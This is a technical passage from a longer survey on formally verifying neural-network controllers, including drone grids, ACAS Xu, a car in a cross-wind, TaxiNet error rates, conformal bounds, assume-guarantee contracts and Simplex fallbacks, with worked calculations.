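The number of neurons does not appear in this formula. BehaVerify takes longer to fill in the table for a larger network, but the number of rows stays the same. The table does grow quickly with the number of inputs and their ranges. Doubling the width and height of the grid multiplies the rows by 16, and adding the battery level as a whole number from 1 to 100 would multiply them by 100.

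A table also reproduces the network more faithfully than fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds the weights, because it stores the outputs the network produced when it ran, including any effects of rounding. The drone's processor might still round differently and produce another output where two scores are almost equal.

The main restriction is that a table needs inputs with finitely many values. BehaVerify can now also encode each layer as piecewise-linear formulas, for inputs that are continuous or have too many values to list. The 2026 experiments all use tables, so they don't show how well these newer encodings work.

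### Larger grids and aircraft

The larger 2025 grid has 2,500 squares, giving 6,250,000 combinations of drone and target squares. Serbinowska and colleagues proved that the drone never enters an obstacle on this grid in 29.32 seconds, including 11.75 seconds to build the model. They stopped the liveness check after an hour without a result. On the smaller grid, the running times of the two checks differed by about a tenth of a second.

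A likely reason is that some of the sets nuXmv has to represent are more complex than others. If the network avoids every obstacle, the reachable states are roughly those with the drone on a free square, wherever the target is, which a small diagram can represent. The set of states from which the drone arrives within 20 moves is much less regular, because it depends on the drone's square and the target's square together, the obstacles between them, and the route the network takes. The backward search may need another such set for every additional move, and routes on the larger grid can be long.

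The researchers also applied the table method to the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. They first looked at single advisories in a small region of encounters, with whole numbers as inputs. One of their properties was that "weak left" always follows "weak left" there. Five properties of this kind hold in the region, and a sixth, that "strong right" follows "clear of conflict", is false. As the region grew, so did the times:

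| Inputs per network | Translating | Building the model | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,524 | 1.6 s | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| 109,989 | 9.2 s | 20.6 s | 12.2 s |
| 456,775 | 38.3 s | 115.3 s | stopped after 10 minutes |

Each of the five tables has one row for each of 456,775 inputs, which makes about 2.3 million rows in total, just over a third as many as in the large grid's table. Yet nuXmv proved the invariant for the grid in half a minute and did not finish the check for the aircraft. This surprised Serbinowska and colleagues, who suspect the cause is that all five tables determine the same variable, the next advisory. The number of rows is therefore only a rough guide to how long a check will take.

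Properties of single advisories can be checked without a model checker. Neural network verifiers can often check a property of an ACAS Xu network in about two seconds, and they cover every real number in a region, whereas these tables cover only whole numbers. nuXmv is useful for properties of a sequence of advisories. Serbinowska and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the proof between the two kinds of tool and replacing the tables with proved statements about the networks.

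The researchers had to simplify their own closed-loop model of ACAS Xu considerably so that nuXmv could check it. The model checks the distance between the aircraft only every six seconds. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,000 feet per second cover 6,000 feet in that time, so they could collide between checks without violating the invariant. This is one reason the researchers do not treat the proof as evidence that ACAS Xu is safe.

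### Two networks with almost the same accuracy

On the ten-by-ten grid, a table gives exact answers about the whole closed loop, because the drone really does move from square to square. In 2026, Serbinowska and colleagues published an experiment on such a grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks with 1,000 hidden neurons each. One reached an accuracy of 1.0 on the training data, and the other 0.9995. They then checked the same two properties for both:

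| | Accuracy 1.0 | Accuracy 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is never in an obstacle | proved, 0.87 s | proved, 0.95 s |
| At every point, the target is in an obstacle or the drone eventually reaches it | proved, 9.24 s | false, 33.15 s |

In the counterexample, the second network repeatedly chooses an action that makes no progress, so the drone stops short of its target and never arrives.

The grid has 78 free squares and therefore 78 × 78 = 6,084 pairs of them. If the training data contained each pair once, an accuracy of 0.9995 means the network got about three pairs wrong.

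A few mistakes can make many flights fail, because flights to the same target share squares. Suppose the target lies at the end of a narrow passage between obstacles, and the network wrongly outputs "stay put" on the last square before the target. Every flight to that target must cross this square, so this one mistake makes the drone fail from all 77 other free squares.

How long the drone stays stuck depends on the rules around the network. If the tree requests a new target only on arrival, the drone hovers forever. The 2025 version of the tree also requests one after "stay put", so the drone would usually move again soon. The liveness property would still be false, because the environment can pick the same target every time. If targets were chosen at random, the drone would almost certainly escape. Such a counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but engineers still have to judge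 how likely it is.

Serbinowska and colleagues remark that a query about the network alone cannot simply express this failure. That is right in general, but a network verifier could catch hovering, the easiest case, by checking that the network never outputs "stay put" when the target is on a different, free square. The second network might well fail that check. But a network can pass it and still never reach the target, for example by outputting "right" in column 3 and "left" in column 4. One could rule out such loops with a property of single calls by requiring every move to shorten the remaining route, but this would also reject a network that takes a harmless detour and arrives a little later. The model checker follows the sequence of moves, so it accepts the detour and rejects the loop.

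Accuracy can also understate how good a network is. If the target is two squares to the right and two squares up, with nothing in the way, "right" and "up" are equally good first moves. The training data contains only the move that the path-finding algorithm chose, so the other counts as an error. A network that makes many of these harmless errors could pass both checks with a lower accuracy than the network that failed.

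High accuracy also does not determine which property will fail. In 2025, the researchers checked two other networks that made mistakes. One flew the drone into an obstacle, and the other left it stuck. The second network from 2026 avoids all the obstacles, but its accuracy did not guarantee that it would.

For the network with an accuracy of 1.0, the training result may have been nearly as strong as the proof. On such a small grid, the training data can include every pair of free squares, and a network that agrees with a correct path-finding algorithm on all of them will always arrive. If the inputs are precise measurements, however, the training data can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the network is correct on the rest.

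The counterexample in this experiment proves that a network can score 99.95% in training and still fail to get the drone to its target. The experiment covered two networks on one small grid, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether it is more common on larger grids. Serbinowska and colleagues include the models for both networks in their published software, with commands to repeat the check and draw the drone's path in the counterexample.

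The grid model also leaves out many of the difficulties of real flight. The drone always moves exactly one square in the chosen direction, the obstacles stay where they were during training, and the four whole numbers that the network receives are always correct. A real drone would have to estimate its square from a camera or a satellite signal, and the model has no variable for an error in that estimate.

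## Whether the symbols mean what the proof assumes

A car with a camera receives pixels instead of the drone's four whole numbers, and it may have to follow a rule such as "stop for a pedestrian". Proving that the car's network obeys this rule requires a formula for the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, just as nobody has one for images of cats, and a faster computer doesn't help because there is no exact statement to check.

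### The embedding gap

Even without a camera, specifications and networks use different quantities. An engineer may specify a car's position in meters from the middle of the road, while the network usually receives rescaled numbers without units. The embedding gap is the difference between the meaningful quantities in a specification and the raw vectors that a network receives. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the name for the resulting practical problem, which is that engineers lack a good way to prove that a fact about the vectors implies the requirement about the meaningful quantities.

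They consider a program that needs some function, such as a steering rule, and gets it from three parts in a row. An embedding e turns meaningful quantities into a vector, the network f computes another vector, and an unembedding u turns the result back into something meaningful. For an input x, the program therefore uses u(f(e(x))). The safety proof has three steps:

1. The symbolic step shows that the system is safe if its steering function satisfies a condition Φ.
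2. The translation step shows that the steering function satisfies Φ if the network inside it satisfies a condition Ξ on raw vectors.
3. The network step shows that the trained network satisfies Ξ.

Good tools exist for the first and third steps. Interactive theorem provers such as Lean and Agda are used for the first, but they work poorly on networks, and the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers can handle the third step. Neither suits the second, because network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, and a person using a theorem prover might have to write out a condition on tens of thousands of inputs.

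### A car in a cross-wind

The example in *Vehicle* is a car on a straight road 6 meters wide, with wind blowing from the side. The wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 meters. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never be more than 3 meters from the middle of the road.

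Let p be the car's position across the road, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed, r the sensor reading and c the controller. A prime marks the value one step later:

w′ = w + shift,  p′ = p + v + w′

r′ = p′ + sensor error,  v′ = v + c(r′, r)

The condition Φ says that whenever both readings are within 3.25 meters of the middle,

|c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r| < 1.25

To see why this is enough, suppose the controller does nothing and the wind stays constant. The car then moves as far in the next step as it did in the last one, which takes it from p′ to 2p′ − p. The ideal controller cancels this by answering −(2r′ − r), and Φ allows it to miss by up to 1.25. Adding the largest wind shift and the errors in the two readings, one of which counts double, puts the car's next distance from the middle below

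1.25 + 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 3

The car is still on the road, so its next reading is within 3.25 meters of the middle and Φ applies again. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this proof by inductive invariant in Agda. The proof has no slack, since the four terms use up exactly half the width of the road.

The embedding rescales readings between −4 and 4 meters to numbers between 0 and 1, so x₀ = (r′ + 4)/8 and x₁ = (r + 4)/8. The unembedding leaves the network's output y unchanged. Substituting these into Φ gives Ξ. For all x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625,

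2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

Nothing in this line shows that it describes a road, and if an engineer typed 2.57 instead of 2.75, the verifier might still return a valid proof of the wrong condition. Engineers normally write such a condition three times, once each for training, the verifier and the theorem prover, and nobody proves that the three versions agree. With the Vehicle tool, they write it once, in meters. Vehicle then generates a loss for training, two queries for the network verifier Marabou, and Agda code for the symbolic proof. It also converts any counterexample back into meters.

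Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations into the loss and the queries are sound, but have not proved this for the export to Agda. Agda also accepts the verdict of the verifier, Marabou, without checking it. If someone retrains the network afterwards, the Agda proof fails, because Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file that Marabou checked.

This works because the embedding is a formula. For a camera, the embedding would have to turn a street scene into an image, accounting for the lens, the light and the color of a pedestrian's coat. Nobody can write a formula for that, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not easy to apply to computer vision.

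### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the missing formula with another network. Let f be the network that drives the car, and let g be a network trained only to detect stop signs. For every image x, the requirement is then

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Both networks are explicit formulas, so a verifier can check the statement. The researchers extended Marabou to handle several networks at once and tested it on images of ten kinds of German traffic sign, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. For each kind of sign, they trained a classifier with three hidden layers of 12 neurons and a detector with three hidden layers of 5. They proved for every pair that whenever the detector recognizes its sign, the classifier gives the same answer. For handwritten digits, the same property failed in every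 check that finished.

Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution of the sign images explains the difference. The property would also hold trivially for a detector that never outputs "yes", so a proof like this needs a separate check that the detector works.

A specification network can also exclude meaningless inputs. Without one, the verifier's counterexamples for the digit classifiers were mostly random noise. The researchers added an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input and does so poorly for images unlike its training images. When they required the autoencoder to reproduce each counterexample well, the counterexamples looked much more like digits.

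The second network may be wrong too. If snow covers part of a stop sign and both networks miss it, the "if" part of the requirement is false, so the requirement holds for this image and the car drives on. Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train the two networks on different data, and preferable to give them different architectures, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing organizations could supply reference networks.

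Even if the detector is imperfect, the proof guarantees that the car's network misses only stop signs that the detector also misses. If tests show that the detector misses at most one sign in 1,000, the car's network does no worse on the same kind of images. That rate has to come from data because the proof cannot supply it.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Good test results for a whole system don't show that its symbols are right, especially if the network learned them only through a rule. DeepProbLog can learn to read digits from nothing but correct sums. A car could similarly learn the symbols "pedestrian" and "red light" from recordings that show only whether the driver stopped, together with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose its network ends up with the two symbols swapped:

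| In the street | What the network reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | stop |
| Neither | neither | drive |

Every decision is correct, so neither training nor testing on decisions reveals the swap. This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes as high accuracy achieved with concepts that have unintended meanings.

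Suppose an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must always stop for pedestrians. The engineer proves that the ambulance never drives on while the symbol "pedestrian" is true. The proof is valid, but when a pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance keeps going. A proof of local robustness would not help, because the network may make the same swap on every similar image.

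*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. "Pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian", so the rule gives the same result if a network swaps the two symbols. In the paper's four-digit example, a network that swaps 1 and 2 still satisfies all the addition constraints. This can happen if the training sums contain 1 and 2 only as a pair, since 1 + 2 = 2 + 1. Adding the example 1 + 1 = 2 would expose the swap, because the network would read it as 2 + 2 and answer 4.

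The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, for example by marking whether each training image shows a pedestrian. This requires the human work that learning from decisions was supposed to save. Another is to train the system to reconstruct its input from the symbols, so that they cannot leave out too much. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limitations of both. Reconstruction, for instance, does not prevent a pure swap, since swapped names carry the same information as correct ones. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, surveys many more remedies but also includes an impossibility result about bounding the risk of shortcuts.

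Not every controller faces this danger. The drone's network outputs movements, so if it confused left with right, the drone would visibly fly the wrong way. When a pedestrian detector is trained on labeled photos, the labels fix what its output means. The detector still makes ordinary mistakes, and a proof about the whole car has to allow for them.

### Replacing the camera with its error rates

One approach is to measure how often the network is wrong and put those rates into the model. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers airplanes along the center line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the airplane's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The airplane must stay within 8 meters of the line and must not turn more than 35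 degrees away from it.

The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted its mistakes. They grouped distances into five classes and headings into three. For headings, the rates were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

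In the model, a random draw with these probabilities replaces both the camera and the network, so the size of the network and the complexity of the images no longer matter. The controller and the airplane's movements are short lists of rules, so PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, can calculate how likely the airplane is to break a limit.

The first two steps are easy to follow by hand. The airplane starts on the center line, heading straight. According to the published rates, it has a 27% chance of turning right by mistake. Once it has done so, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. The chance of failing in this way within two steps is therefore

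0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. This high figure partly reflects how coarse the model is, since with only three headings, two turns in the same direction are already a failure.

PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 steps, but it treats the measured rates as exact. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as "right", so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero, although the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 700 at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but could do so for only four steps within their two-hour limit.

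The analysis assumes that the images are independent samples of the conditions the airplane will meet, and that these conditions do not change. The model also draws each step's error independently, whereas real errors can persist. If the network misreads a straight heading as "left" 30.4% of the time, the probability of three such errors in a row is about 3% when they are independent. If glare on wet pavement causes the errors and lasts for all three steps, the probability is close to 30%.

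A later study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), deals with part of this problem by measuring separate error rates for bright and dark images. Using a single error rate for all the images amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random at every step.

The same issue affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. A check inside the network rejects suspicious images, and the system then takes another picture, giving up after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and on these the network read the heading correctly 76% of the time, compared with 70% overall. A dirty lens could easily cause ten rejections in a row, which would occur only about three times in 100 million if rejections were independent.

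### What a 95% bound promises

Instead of modeling every kind of mistake, one can bound the size of the error. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, tested this on a simulated car in a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to gain speed by rolling back and forth. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and another chooses the thrust. (The simulator supplies the car's true velocity.)

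Their bounds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no model of the camera. Suppose engineers record 1,500 runs, note the largest position error in each, and sort these errors by size. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the 1,426th recorded error is therefore at least

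1,426/1,501 ≈ 0.95

Blur causes much larger errors at some positions in the valley than at others, so the researchers divide the valley into as many as seven regions, each with its own bound. To keep the overall chance of failure at 5%, they allow each of seven bounds to fail with a probability of 5%/7, or about 0.7%. A reachability tool then treats the error as a disturbance that may take any value within the bound. This guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the car stays inside the computed sets for all 90 steps of a run.

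With seven regions, the widest of these sets measured 0.115, in a valley 1.8 units long. Earlier bounds that depend on the time step instead of the position gave 0.225. The region-based computation took about five times as long, because the tool follows a separate set for every region it touches. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, later reduced the time-based figure to 0.177 by tuning with more data, so the region-based bounds are still tighter, but by less than before. In 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the region-based bounds in 94.7% to 96.1% of cases, depending on the number of regions and how the allowed failures were divided among them.

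The 95% applies to whole runs, with random starting positions and random errors. It does not hold separately for each starting position, so the bound could fail on every run that starts from a rare position. A run that exceeds the bound may still be safe, but the proof no longer covers it.

The guarantee also requires new runs to use the same controller and come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The position network was not trained on blurred images, but the method still worked because the recorded runs contained blur. The guarantee doesn't apply if fog appears only after the recording.

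For a real vehicle, a 5% chance of failure is far too high, and reducing it takes a lot of data. With N recorded runs, this method cannot give a finite bound for a failure probability below 1/(N + 1), because even the largest recorded error would not be a safe enough bound. A failure probability of one in a million, split equally among seven regions, would take about seven million runs.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite the region-based bounds as an example of information that should accompany a symbol. They want a detector that outputs "pedestrian" to also give its evidence, its estimated uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, it should report "unknown" instead. The rules could then slow the car down, whereas a bare "no pedestrian" would let it continue.

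### Reasoning with uncertain symbols

Systems such as DeepProbLog already pass on a probability with each symbol. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, prove how much the result of the reasoning can change when the image changes slightly. In their main example, one network reports whether there is a red light or a car in front, and a second network chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is to brake if there is either a red light or a car in front. The probability that the system obeys the rule is

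P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

If the four probabilities are, in order, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The researchers count an image as robust if the result stays above 0.5 for every allowed change to the pixels.

Suppose the allowed changes let P(brake) vary from 0.6 to 0.9, P(accelerate) from 0.1 to 0.4, P(red light) from 0.3 to 0.4 and P(car in front) from 0.5 to 0.6. Each probability appears in the formula only once and is never squared, so if the four could vary independently, the extreme results would occur with each at one end of its range. With n probabilities, there are 2ⁿ such combinations. For a complicated rule, computing the result for even one combination is hard because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the situations in which the rule holds. This is a weighted form of counting a formula's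 solutions, a problem in the class #P. Finding exact bounds combines the search with the counting, and Manginas and colleagues show that it is NP^#P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem an NP algorithm could solve if it could do each #P count in a single step.

Their remedy is to do the counting once, in advance. They compile the rule into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, like the formula above, and attach it to the outputs of the networks. An ordinary network verifier can then treat the whole system as one large network and use interval bounds. For the ranges above, these give a lower bound of

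0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.624

The true minimum is 0.696. Interval bounds give a lower value, 0.624, because they ignore that the car accelerates with probability 0.4 whenever it brakes with probability 0.6. The proof still succeeds because 0.624 is above 0.5.

Manginas and colleagues measured the effect of this looseness on sums of handwritten digits. With five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, their method proved 76.7% of the test cases robust, and exact bounds for the reasoning part raised this only to 78.3%. When they allowed changes of up to 0.01, the exact version did not finish any case with five or six digits in 72 hours.

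They also tested the braking rule on dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels, using two six-layer networks. The verifier needed about 0.09 seconds per image. It proved 96.8% of the images robust to changes of up to 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, even the largest of these changes is smaller than the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. Interval bounds become very loose in deep networks, so the low figures don't prove that the networks are fragile. The researchers expect that special training would allow proofs for larger changes.

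Even a proof that covered much larger changes would only relate the car's action to the first network's output, which may be wrong. Suppose the light is red, but the first network assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of "red light" and "car in front", and the second network accelerates with probability 0.95. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.91, so the system counts as obeying the rule while the car drives through the red light.

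## Contracts, safe fallbacks and whether symbolic structure helps

A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. This lets engineers prove facts about one component at a time. The condition Daggitt and colleagues set for the car in a cross-wind is a contract. It requires the controller's output to stay close to the ideal one if the sensor readings are within a given range.

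### The assume-guarantee rule

Let A be a network's assumption and G its guarantee. The assume-guarantee rule combines three facts:

1. Whenever A holds for the network's input, G holds for its output.
2. A holds at the start.
3. If A and G hold at one step, the system is safe during that step and A holds again at the next.

By induction, the system is safe at every step. A network verifier can prove fact 1. Facts 2 and 3 concern only the rules and the plant, so their proofs don't involve the network's weights.

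For the drone on the grid, A is the condition that the drone is on a free square and the network's four inputs are correct. G is the condition that the network's answer is not the direction of an adjacent obstacle. A move that avoids the adjacent obstacles ends on a free square, so A holds again. If engineers retrain the network, they have to recheck only fact 1.

This argument is valid even though the network's guarantee depends on the drone's position and the position depends on the network, because the guarantee at one step supports the assumption at the next. A circular argument lacks this order in time. Suppose a camera system gives the correct position as long as the drone flies slowly, and the network chooses a slow speed as long as the position is correct. Both contracts can hold while the drone flies fast with a wrong position, because then neither assumption is true. The argument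 is no longer circular if the drone takes off slowly and each position estimate depends only on the speed one step earlier.

A guarantee can also be too weak. A network that always answers "stay put" satisfies G, so G can't be used to prove that the drone arrives. The guarantee "command a turn" was similarly too weak, because the two networks satisfied it while steering an aircraft in a zigzag toward an obstacle.

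Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts of this kind for autonomous systems that contain deep networks. It is difficult to find a guarantee that is strong enough for the system and still true of the network. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) consider this essentially as hard as finding a loop invariant for a program.

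BehaVerify's table encoding avoids the search because a complete lookup table is the most detailed contract possible. It gives the network's exact output for each input, so every true statement about the network's outputs follows from it. But the table can have millions of rows, and it describes only one network, so after retraining some rows change and the model checker has to start again. A short contract can still hold after retraining, but it also allows behavior that the network never shows. For example, if the contract guarantees only that the drone avoids adjacent obstacles, the model checker must include the case where the drone flies back and forth forever. It will then report that arrival is not certain, even if the real network always gets the drone to its destination.

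### A racing car, one segment at a time

Contracts can divide a route as well as a controller. *Case Study* (2019) examined a small racing car, the F1/10, which a single network steered along a hallway where every turn was 90 degrees to the right. Extending a proof about such a car to a long or unfamiliar track is difficult, because over-approximation errors build up and a proof for one track doesn't apply to another.

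Ivanov and colleagues therefore divided tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Their simulated car uses LiDAR, a laser-based sensor, to measure its distance to the walls in 21 directions. One network steers along straights and through 90-degree turns, and another steers through 120-degree turns. For left turns, the controller mirrors the sensor readings and the steering command. Six more small networks identify the current segment and detect when the car has left it.

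Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a time limit and without hitting a wall.
- Every state in a segment's exit region lies in the entry region of any segment that may follow.

By induction, the car can then complete any sequence of these segments, however long. The proof therefore covers safety and also a liveness property.

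The regions are small. On a track 1.5 meters wide, the computed entry region extends only from 75 to 83 centimeters from the left wall, with headings within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. A program found these limits by simulating many runs and adjusting the regions to fit them. Simulation can't prove that the regions work, so the researchers used a verifier, enlarging the regions slightly for the proof. They needed three or four rounds of training with different rewards to get networks that passed.

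The networks that identify the segment can be wrong. The LiDAR has a range of 5 meters, so a car entering a sharp turn may receive the same readings as on a straight. Ivanov and colleagues verified each segment with all the networks included, so the proof allows for the wrong network steering for a while. Assuming correct identification would have made the proof easier, but the proof would not have covered the real controller.

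To limit the growth of errors, they cut each entry region into pieces and verified each piece separately. The times for turns depended heavily on what the controller knew and when it could switch:

| Version of the car | Pieces per turn | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its true position, heading and segment | 24 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Uses LiDAR and can switch exactly at a boundary | 20 | 2.2 to 3.0 hours |
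| Uses LiDAR and can switch only every 0.1 seconds | 1,000 | 5.8 to 12.2 hours |

In the most realistic version, the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computing. If each piece used one core, this would have occupied the researchers' 80-core computer for 19 days. Switching exactly at the boundaries would have needed about 208 hours, 175 times less. At 2.4 meters per second, the car travels 24 centimeters in a tenth of a second, so it may be that far into a new segment before the controller can react. Dividing the track therefore creates extra work, because the proof has to cover all these positions.

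A faster network verifier would hardly have helped, because calculations about the networks took up only about 5% of the time for each turn. Much of the difficulty came from the laser beams, since the verifier must consider both cases when a beam might hit either of two walls. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

The proof applies to a simulated car with a constant throttle, exact distance measurements and no other traffic. Pearce (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, points out that the steering network was not trained to handle a bystander on the track or a car in front. Pearce's method switches between several controllers, each verified in advance, while the car is driving. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* also divides the track by segment.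 Its model includes perception errors, but it assumes that a detector always identifies the current segment correctly, an assumption Ivanov and colleagues did not need.

### Deriving the contract from the physics

The contracts for the racing car came from simulated runs. Teuber and colleagues derive theirs from a proof about the plant, so their guarantee also has no time limit.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the method with a very simple car. Its position p must stay above zero, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. Until the next decision, the car can move by at most Tv, so a velocity is safe if

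p + Tv > 0

A person proves once that every controller satisfying p + Tv > 0 keeps the car safe forever. With p = 3 meters and T = 0.5 seconds, for example, any velocity v above −6 meters per second is safe. The contract for a network is to assume p > 0 and guarantee p + Tv > 0. For more complicated systems, the ModelPlex method derives the formula from the proved model.

The network's half of the proof can then be fairly quick. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLU neurons, over the whole range of inputs for an intruder in level flight. The two safe networks took about 20 minutes each. The six unsafe ones took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours because the program listed every region of counterexamples, up to 49,428 for one network.

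These times can't be compared directly with those for the racing car, because the tasks are different and Teuber and colleagues could start from an invariant that other researchers had already found and proved. They also say that too few networks are safe for an unlimited time, which now limits further case studies. One of their own networks, which steered an airship, did very well in simulation but was provably unsafe for a large part of its inputs, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail.

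Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car that follows another on a highway. The invariant requires that the two cars would stop at least a car's length apart if the one in front braked as hard as possible and the one behind managed only its weakest guaranteed braking. A network chooses whether the following car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. The verifier found after 3.6 hours that the network was unsafe, and the researchers report 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment.

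Before that, they had also found that "brake" in the simulator's default setting did not match the written specification, in which it always slows a moving car. The simulator's "brake" only lowers a target speed by 5 meters per second, so a car traveling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to this simulator. The researchers therefore trained a new network whose actions control the acceleration directly.

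Some plants are too complicated for this approach. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies small drones that may stay in the air indefinitely. The available tools for verification over unlimited time could not handle the complexity of the drones' equations. The researchers had to replace their goal with two weaker ones: a property of the network that leaves out the drone's overall motion, and a requirement that the drone come close to the planned path within a fixed time.

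### Fallbacks and shields

Engineers can also enforce a contract that the network does not satisfy on its own. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the system while it runs and hands control to a simple, verified controller if the network's actions may be unsafe. Sprague and Ögren's behavior trees use a safety controller in a similar way. A shield intervenes less drastically by removing only the unsafe actions.

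Suppose the highway network assigns a probability of 0.6 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding the car's speed constant and 0.1 to braking, and the proved formula forbids only accelerating. A Simplex monitor would reject the network's choice and switch to the fallback, which brakes. The shield that Prebet and colleagues describe picks the most probable of the permitted actions, so the car keeps its speed.

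Neither method requires a proof about the network. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the network may output any action but the monitor determines whether it can be carried out. Other things still have to be proved.

The monitor has to detect the danger, but it may miss the same pedestrian as the network if both rely on the same camera. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties depend on hidden physical states or on future behavior, and others take too long to check while the system is running. Engineers can use tests to choose a threshold, such as how uncertain a detector may be before the fallback takes over, but this doesn't give a formal guarantee. Prebet and colleagues had planned to use their shield only when the traffic behaved as in their model. The simulator differed from the model so much that the shield would have been inactive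 in most situations, so they relaxed this check.

The switch also has to come in time. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 m/s² needs

20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters

to stop. If the monitor checks only every half second, the car may travel another 10 meters before the next check, so the fallback must take over at 50 meters. If the network could accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the car would travel 10.25 meters and reach 21 meters per second, and would then need 44.1 meters to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene at about 54.4 meters. Some monitors compute the reachable states as the system runs instead of using a formula like this, but they have to finish before the next check.

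Switching back and forth can cause failures of its own, even between two good controllers. Suppose a vehicle's state consists of two errors, x and y, both of which should be zero. At each step, one controller changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and the other changes it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they take turns, starting from (0, 1), the state becomes

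(2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), then (0, 16)

and so on, doubling at every step. Here it would be enough to let each controller run for at least two steps before switching. In general, engineers need an invariant that covers both controllers and the switches between them.

All of this assumes that a safe fallback exists. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in midair. Prebet and colleagues see the lack of an obvious fallback as one reason to verify the network itself.

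### A proposal for foundation models

Monitors and contracts are central to Zheng and colleagues' research agenda for vehicles and robots that use foundation models (large, general-purpose models such as language models and models that interpret images). Nobody can write a complete specification for such a model, so the researchers propose that it should not directly control the vehicle or robot, and that proofs should concentrate on the parts around it.

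In their design, a foundation model can help turn camera images into a symbolic world model, which lists objects, their positions and the relations between them. Symbolic reasoning and planning then use this list, and a Simplex layer supervises the result. The proofs would cover three kinds of connection:

- Contracts have to fit together, so that each component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption.
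- Interfaces have to preserve meaning, including units, coordinates and uncertainty.
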